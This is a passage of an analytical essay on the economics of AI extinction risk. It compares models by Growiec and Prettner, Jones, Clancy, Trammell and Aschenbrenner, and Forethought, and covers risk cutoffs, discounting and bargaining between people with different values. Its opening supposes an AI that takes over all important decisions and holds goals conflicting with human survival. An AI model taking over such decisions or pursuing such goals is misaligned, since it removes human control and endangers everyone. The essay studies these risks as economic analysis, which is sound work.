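Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach the most cautious conclusions of the three. ("p(doom)" is shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.) They suppose that AI takes over all important decisions, so slow human work no longer limits the economy. Consumption might then grow by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. But the AI may have goals that conflict with human survival, or it may start with good goals and fail to correct them as circumstances change.

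With a ρ of 3%, their planner accepts up to a 45% risk of immediate extinction if γ = 1, but only 0.28% if γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% if γ = 2. The corresponding figures in *The A.I. Dilemma* are far higher, and the AI scenario is not the main reason.

It comes from the value of a year of life. Jones sets it at 6 years of consumption for every γ, to match American data. Growiec and Prettner do not fit it to data. They measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level at which utility is zero, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. If people consume $47,000 a year, subsistence is then one dollar a year. With γ above 1, this puts people so close to the ceiling that they have almost nothing to gain from growth. The table shows what their figures imply, and what the cutoffs would be if a year of life were instead worth 6 years of consumption:

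| γ | Their cutoff | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Cutoff if that value were 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 7.8% |

Curvature still matters a great deal in the last column, but it no longer leads to extreme caution. Nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth 47,000 years of consumption, and few planners would defend that figure. The starting point deserves as much attention as γ.

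Growiec and Prettner's results also show that the effect of patience depends on whether utility has a ceiling. They write that a more patient society accepts a higher risk of immediate extinction because it gives more weight to later riches. Their table supports this for γ = 1, where utility has no ceiling and lowering ρ from 3% to 0.2% raises the cutoff for acceptable risk from 45% to 88%. But at γ = 1.5, where utility has a ceiling, the same change lowers the cutoff from 0.28% to 0.08%. Later riches add little utility in that case, so greater patience mainly adds weight to what extinction would take away.

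Jones treated the danger from AI as a single event, while Growiec and Prettner also consider extinction that comes later. At a ρ of 3% and a γ of 1.5, their planner would develop an AI that is certain to wipe out humanity, as long as this happened at least 196 years after the AI took over. This is consistent with refusing a 0.3% risk today, because at a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after 196 years has only 0.28% of the total weight. With a ρ of 0.2%, the planner would insist on at least 3,567 years. Someone who finds it outrageous to sacrifice all later generations for two centuries of wealth has a good reason to reject a ρ of 3%, and would have the same reason if the danger were an asteroid.

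### How much to pay for safety

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption their planner would give up to make AI safe. Even with γ = 1, and again assuming 30% growth and a ρ of 3%, she would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

The 87.5% is less drastic than it sounds, because the planner gives it up from consumption that grows by 30% a year. People return to today's level in about seven years and then become immensely rich. More importantly, the figure is what the planner would give up to remove the whole risk. How much to spend depends on how far each extra pound reduces the risk, and even a planner who would pay almost anything for safety should not fund research that doesn't reduce it. Their conclusion is plausible, because current spending is tiny and even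 a small reduction in risk would be worth a lot to their planner. But it needs evidence that more money would buy such a reduction, which their calculation does not provide.

### Whether γ can describe attitudes to extinction

In these models, γ also affects how willing humanity should be to risk its own extinction. Growiec and Prettner admit that it is not obvious how a person's wish to spread consumption evenly over her life relates to her caution about extinction. They call this uncharted territory and urge caution about their results. Separate parameters for risk and time would make the analysis more rigorous, they say, but would also give planners another parameter to disagree about.

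They also doubt that society can learn how much extinction risk to accept from the risks that individuals take with their own lives, because a person who dies usually leaves behind children and neighbours who carry on, and extinction leaves nobody. This threatens the calibration in *The A.I. Dilemma*, since economists infer the $250,000 value of a year of life from how people treat small dangers to themselves. Jones acknowledges a similar problem. In his model, a tenth of the population dying is as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of death is the same. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, since a society can recover from losing a tenth of its members. A planner who agrees with them should accept less risk than Jones's cutoffs allow, whatever the values of γ and ρ.

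## What uncertainty about weights does to the advice of AI models

A model whose advice depends on γ is of limited use to a planner who doesn't know γ. If AI would make consumption grow by 10% a year, Jones's risk cutoff is 35% when γ is 1.01 and 4.9% when γ is 2. Suppose a planner is equally confident in the two values and puts the chance of extinction at 10%. Under the model, she should go ahead with AI if γ is 1.01 but refuse it if γ is 2.

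### Combining the cutoffs

Jones reports a separate cutoff for each γ and does not combine them. The following calculation, which is not his, takes only the cutoffs from his work and combines them by expected choiceworthiness.

Since extinction counts as zero, each cutoff implies that

value without AI = (1 − d*) × value of successful AI

With γ = 1.01, the world without AI is therefore worth 65% as much as successful AI, and with γ = 2 it is worth 95.1% as much. Each percentage compares the two outcomes within a single theory. To average across the theories, the planner also has to decide which outcome has the same value under each of them.

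Suppose each theory values the world without AI at 1. Successful AI is then worth 1/0.65 = 1.538 on the first theory and 1/0.951 = 1.052 on the second, which averages 1.295. The gamble is worthwhile if the chance of survival times 1.295 is more than 1, so the chance of survival must be above 1/1.295, or 77.2%. The combined cutoff is therefore a 22.8% risk of not surviving.

The second method sets the value of successful AI at 1 under each theory. The world without AI is then worth 0.65 under one theory and 0.951 under the other, which averages 0.8005. The probability of survival must exceed 80.05%, so the combined cutoff is 20.0%. This method always gives the ordinary average of the theories' cutoffs. The first method never gives a lower cutoff, because it gives more influence to the theory on which AI would improve the world most.

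Jones's utility functions all give a year of life today the same value in years of consumption, which suggests a third scale. If an extra pound today also has the same value under both theories, the world without AI is worth about 350 and successful AI 538 under the first theory, and about 325 and 342 under the second. The combined cutoff is then 23.3%.

The choice of scale hardly matters here, and at a 10% risk the planner should accept the gamble on all three scales. She would accept it even if her confidence in γ = 1.01 were only 17% on the second scale, or 12% on the first. If γ is 2, she loses about 5% of the value of the world without AI by accepting, whereas if γ is 1.01 she gains 38%. Someone who finds this reckless may decide that she was never 12% confident in a utility function under which a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable. That is fair if she lowers her confidence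 because the implication seems wrong, and not just to get the answer she wants.

Uncertainty about the risk itself is easier to handle, because averaging probabilities does not require a common scale for values. If someone thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, they can use 10%, since on each theory the value of the gamble falls in proportion to the risk.

### When one theory promises infinite value

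The scale matters much more if successful AI brings a singularity in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. The cutoff for extinction risk is then 100% for γ = 1 and 7.1% for γ = 2. If the world without AI is worth 1 under both theories, successful AI is worth infinity under the first and 1.076 under the second. The average of the two is infinite, so the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction.

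If successful AI instead has a value of 1 under both theories, the world without AI has a value of 0 under the first, because any finite value is zero as a fraction of an infinite one, and 0.929 under the second. The average is 0.4645, so the combined cutoff is about 53.5%.

| What both theories value at 1 | 10% growth (γ = 1.01 or 2) | Singularity (γ = 1 or 2) |
|---|---|---|
| The world without AI | 22.8% | 100% |
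| Successful AI | 20.0% | 53.5% |

Lowering her confidence in γ = 1 to 1% would reduce the second figure to 8%, but the first would stay at 100% even if her confidence were one in a billion. On the first scale, a planner who is almost certain that utility is bounded must therefore act as if it were unbounded.

This result is very fragile. If she gives her 1% to γ = 1.01 instead of γ = 1, the cutoff falls from 100% to about 18%, although no study of people's behaviour could tell the two values apart. If she keeps γ = 1 but supposes that AI makes everyone a million times richer at once, instead of infinitely rich, the cutoff is 8.6%, not far above the 7.1% she would have accepted if she were certain that γ was 2. The logarithm rises so slowly that even a millionfold gain cannot outweigh the other theory. Only an infinite gain can, so she has good reason to distrust advice that depends on one.

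With γ below 1, infinite values can appear without a singularity. In Growiec and Prettner's model, total welfare is finite only if ρ is greater than (1 − γ) times the growth rate. If γ is 0.7 and AI brings 30% growth, ρ must be above 9%. At a ρ of 1%, their planner would therefore build the AI unless immediate extinction were certain. At 0.2%, even ordinary growth of 1.75% makes total welfare infinite, so the model can't rank building the AI against not building it. But if the AI were sure to cause extinction at some later date, a planner with this lower ρ would refuse it however distant the date, because it would end an infinitely valuable future. So even a small probability that γ is 0.7 can settle the planner's decision for or against building, or leave her average undefined, depending on ρ and the extinction risk.

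Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ above 1, but they include lower values partly because a few political leaders or heads of AI companies may make the decision, and such people may be unusually willing to take risks.

Defenders of the first scale can say that both theories describe the same familiar world and differ on how much better it could get, so it is natural to make them match on the familiar part. This scale also stays the same when forecasts about AI change. On the second scale, a planner with γ = 1 who learns that AI will bring a singularity instead of 10% growth must lower the value she gives the present world to zero, although neither that world nor her values have changed.

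Defenders of the second scale can reply that it gives every theory the same range, from extinction to success, so no theory gains influence by assigning larger values to outcomes. They can add that something has gone wrong if one-billionth of a person's confidence settles whether to risk everyone's life. This second point seems right about the singularity, but the problem may lie in the infinite prize rather than the scale.

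Large stakes can also favour caution. Suppose a planner is equally confident that only people now alive count and that future generations count fully. On Bostrom's simplest figures, developing AI is worth an extinction risk of up to 97% on the first view, but only 0.14% on the second if humanity would otherwise last a million years. If a year of life for someone now alive has the same value on both views, the combined cutoff is 0.27%, because the enormous number of future lives that extinction would prevent also count on the second view. If successful AI has a value of 1 on both views, the cutoff is 49%, and if the world without AI has a value of 1 on both, it is 94%. The cutoff depends almost entirely on how the two views are scaled against each other, even though all the values are finite.

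### Discounting what one cannot forecast

Some disagreements that seem to be about weights are really about facts. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) compares the benefits of faster science with the danger that it will soon let small groups engineer deadly viruses. Clancy discounts later benefits even though he sees few ethical reasons to give later people less weight.

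Clancy's reason for discounting was that past trends may stop being a guide to the future. He supposed that each year carries a fixed chance of leaving the present "epistemic regime", for instance because AI transforms the economy or a nuclear war breaks out. He assumed that after such a break, a policy chosen today makes no difference to expected welfare, so the later years cancel out when he compares policies. With a 2% chance of a break each year, an effect a century away would have a weight of 0.98^100, or about 0.13. A ρ of 2% gives almost the same weight, but the two rates respond differently to evidence. Clancy would lower his rate if he could forecast better, so by Sen's test it is not a basic value judgement.

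Mintz-Woo allows for outside shocks in a similar way, but only for those that make a policy irrelevant. Clancy also includes events that make a policy's effects unknown, which is a weaker reason to ignore those effects. Such a policy may still do good or harm on average, and Clancy has to assume that it does neither.

He dropped the assumption when he considered extinction, which removes the people who would have lived in any later regime. Without extinction, he found that faster science is worthwhile as long as its new dangers raise yearly mortality by less than roughly 0.15 percentage points, and the forecasts he used were well below that. With extinction, the answer again depends on how much the long-run future is worth, and on the size of the risk. He took his risk estimates from the 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters disagreed about threats to humanity. The specialists'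 estimates imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. With the specialists' estimates, speeding up science is not worthwhile in one version of his model if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' estimates, the future would have to be worth vastly more to reach the same conclusion.

For the same reason, an economist can't justify the discount rate in a model of dangerous AI just by saying that the future is hard to forecast. Launching the AI may end the present regime, so the later years do not cancel out. Ignorance also affects gains and losses differently, because nobody knows how rich people will be in 2126 if AI succeeds, whereas extinction would certainly leave no one alive. The economist may still make the usual small allowance for extinction from other causes.

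### A result that needs no utility function

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from a model that seems to avoid the dispute over weights. In this model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is, and technology keeps advancing. Humanity's chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X), where X is the sum of the yearly risks over all future years.

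One can also calculate X by multiplying the risk at each level of technology by the time spent there. Faster progress shortens that time. Suppose humanity faces a yearly risk of 0.5% during a dangerous stage and is safe afterward. Its chance of surviving is 82% if the stage lasts 40 years and 90% if it lasts 20. If progress stops during the dangerous stage, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later. If no safe stage exists, X is infinite at any speed. In this model, slowing down therefore never improves the chance of long-run survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that even a return to the technology of 1924, when the risk was perhaps much lower, would mostly make people live through the last century's nuclear standoffs again.

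Neither γ nor ρ appears in this argument, so planners who disagree about both can accept it. But the argument concerns only long-run survival, and how much that matters depends on ρ. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1% now, and that moving on means 50 years at 1%, followed by safety. Staying put forever gives no chance of long-run survival, while moving on gives a 61% chance. If welfare is the same in every year that people survive, then with a ρ of 3%, staying is worth about 32 years of present welfare and moving on is worth about 26. With a ρ of 0.1%, staying is worth about 500 years and moving on about 615. The planner with the higher ρ accepts the argument and still prefers to stay, because most of what she cares about happens before the danger would have passed.

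The curvature of the utility function, γ, matters when Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask why advanced technology would ever become safe. In their second model, technology grows steadily more dangerous, but a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. As people get richer, they give up more, so the yearly risk first rises and then falls. Humanity has a chance of surviving for ever only if γ is above 1.

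The reason is that, under the best policy, the benefit of consuming 1% more must equal the harm from the extra risk. That harm is proportional to the yearly risk times the value of humanity's future. There are three cases:

- With γ above 1, the benefit of another 1% shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of the future approaches a ceiling. The risk must therefore shrink towards zero too, and it does so fast enough for X to be finite.
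- With γ = 1, another 1% is always worth the same, while the value of the future keeps growing. The risk falls, but so slowly that X is infinite.
- With γ below 1, the risk never approaches zero.

This γ describes how planners will behave, which is a question of fact. Someone who thinks γ ought to be 1 can still expect governments to act as if it were 1.5, and so expect a safe future. With γ at 1.5, ρ and growth at 2%, and a present risk of 0.1% a year, Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the chance of survival at about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

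Whether any of this applies to AI depends on where the danger comes from. The models so far assume that it comes from having a technology. If it comes from developing one, each new step may carry the same risk however quickly people take it. Speed then makes no difference, but stopping before a dangerous step helps. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that Jones's AI models place the risk in development, and they find that the effect of speed is ambiguous in general. A superintelligence that either kills everyone when it first runs or turns out to be safe would fit the assumption that danger comes from development better than the assumption that it comes from having the technology.

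Their result also assumes that all technologies speed up or slow down together. They show that advancing dangerous technologies without the protective ones can reduce the chance of survival to zero. Their criticism of slowdowns would not apply to a pause that stopped work on the most powerful AI while safety research continued, and they say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies.

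### Trading instead of agreeing

A planner who can't put her moral theories on one scale might imagine representatives of each theory bargaining over what to do. Bostrom, answering critics of his paper on timing, said that he would not endorse counting only existing people as a complete view, but that it might be one caucus in a "moral parliament". That is a good reason to work out what the view implies, but not to act on it before considering the other theories.

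People who hold different views can also bargain, and may have to if argument never leads them to agree. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives reasons to doubt that it will. People now agree about goods such as health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology has provided plenty of both, people will have to choose what they want for its own sake. The essay compares them to two people who leave the same spot and must still be close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

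Forethought expects advanced AI to correct many mistakes of fact and logic, but not to make people start from the same values or reflect in the same way. If there is a correct morality, it may seem so alien that people who learn of it don't want to follow it. If there isn't, nothing would lead people to the same answer. Even two utilitarians would have to agree on the exact mathematical form of any diminishing returns, and γ is a choice of this kind.

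Patient values might spread even if no one is persuaded to adopt them, because patient people save more and their wealth grows. Forethought replies that people may make the most important decisions before this happens, and that people can be patient for selfish or misguided ends.

The essay is more hopeful about trade, and lists different rates of pure time preference (ρ) among the reasons for it. Suppose two groups each own 50 units of resources today and 50 in a century. The impatient group has a ρ of 3% a year, and the patient group has a ρ of zero. By their own weights, these holdings are worth 52.5 to the impatient group and 100 to the patient one. If the patient group trades 40 of its present units for all 50 of the impatient group's later units, the totals become 90 and 110. Both groups gain without changing their minds about ρ. But the impatient group's descendants will have nothing,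 and they may not feel bound by the bargain, just as Constantine would not once the tenth day arrived.

People with different values of γ can also trade. Suppose successful AI would make everyone 100,000 times richer, and a woman has Jones's utility function with γ = 2, which has a ceiling of 7. If she gave away 99% of her share, she would still be 1,000 times richer than today, with 6.999 units of utility a year. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about 70 times as much to her as the wealth she gave up. She could offer that wealth to a man with γ = 1 in return for waiting a year for safety research. It would nearly double his consumption, adding about 0.69 units of utility a year, or 34 in total at a discount rate of 2%. He would lose about 11.5 units by waiting, so he should accept, even though he would have launched at once without the offer.

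Such a bargain is harder to make in practice, because everyone shares the risk of extinction. If the two of them agree to wait and a third developer launches anyway, she gets nothing from the deal. Forethought thinks superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible and bargaining very easy, but this bargain would have to be made before superintelligence is launched.

Some views also leave little to trade. Someone whose utility has a low ceiling needs few resources, so others can easily satisfy her. Two groups can gain much less from each other if both value every additional galaxy as much as the last but want to use it for different things. Forethought notes that similar views may even be harder to reconcile than very different ones. For example, two people who want to devote the world to different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

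Power can prevent trade as well. If only a few people control AI, they may have no reason to bargain with the rest, and a majority can ban something that a minority values greatly even if allowing it would do the majority little harm. Forethought worries most about threats. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over their resources. If he carries out the threat, the world may be worse than if the two sides had never been able to bargain. Even if he doesn't, the people who care most about avoiding harm may lose most of what they own.
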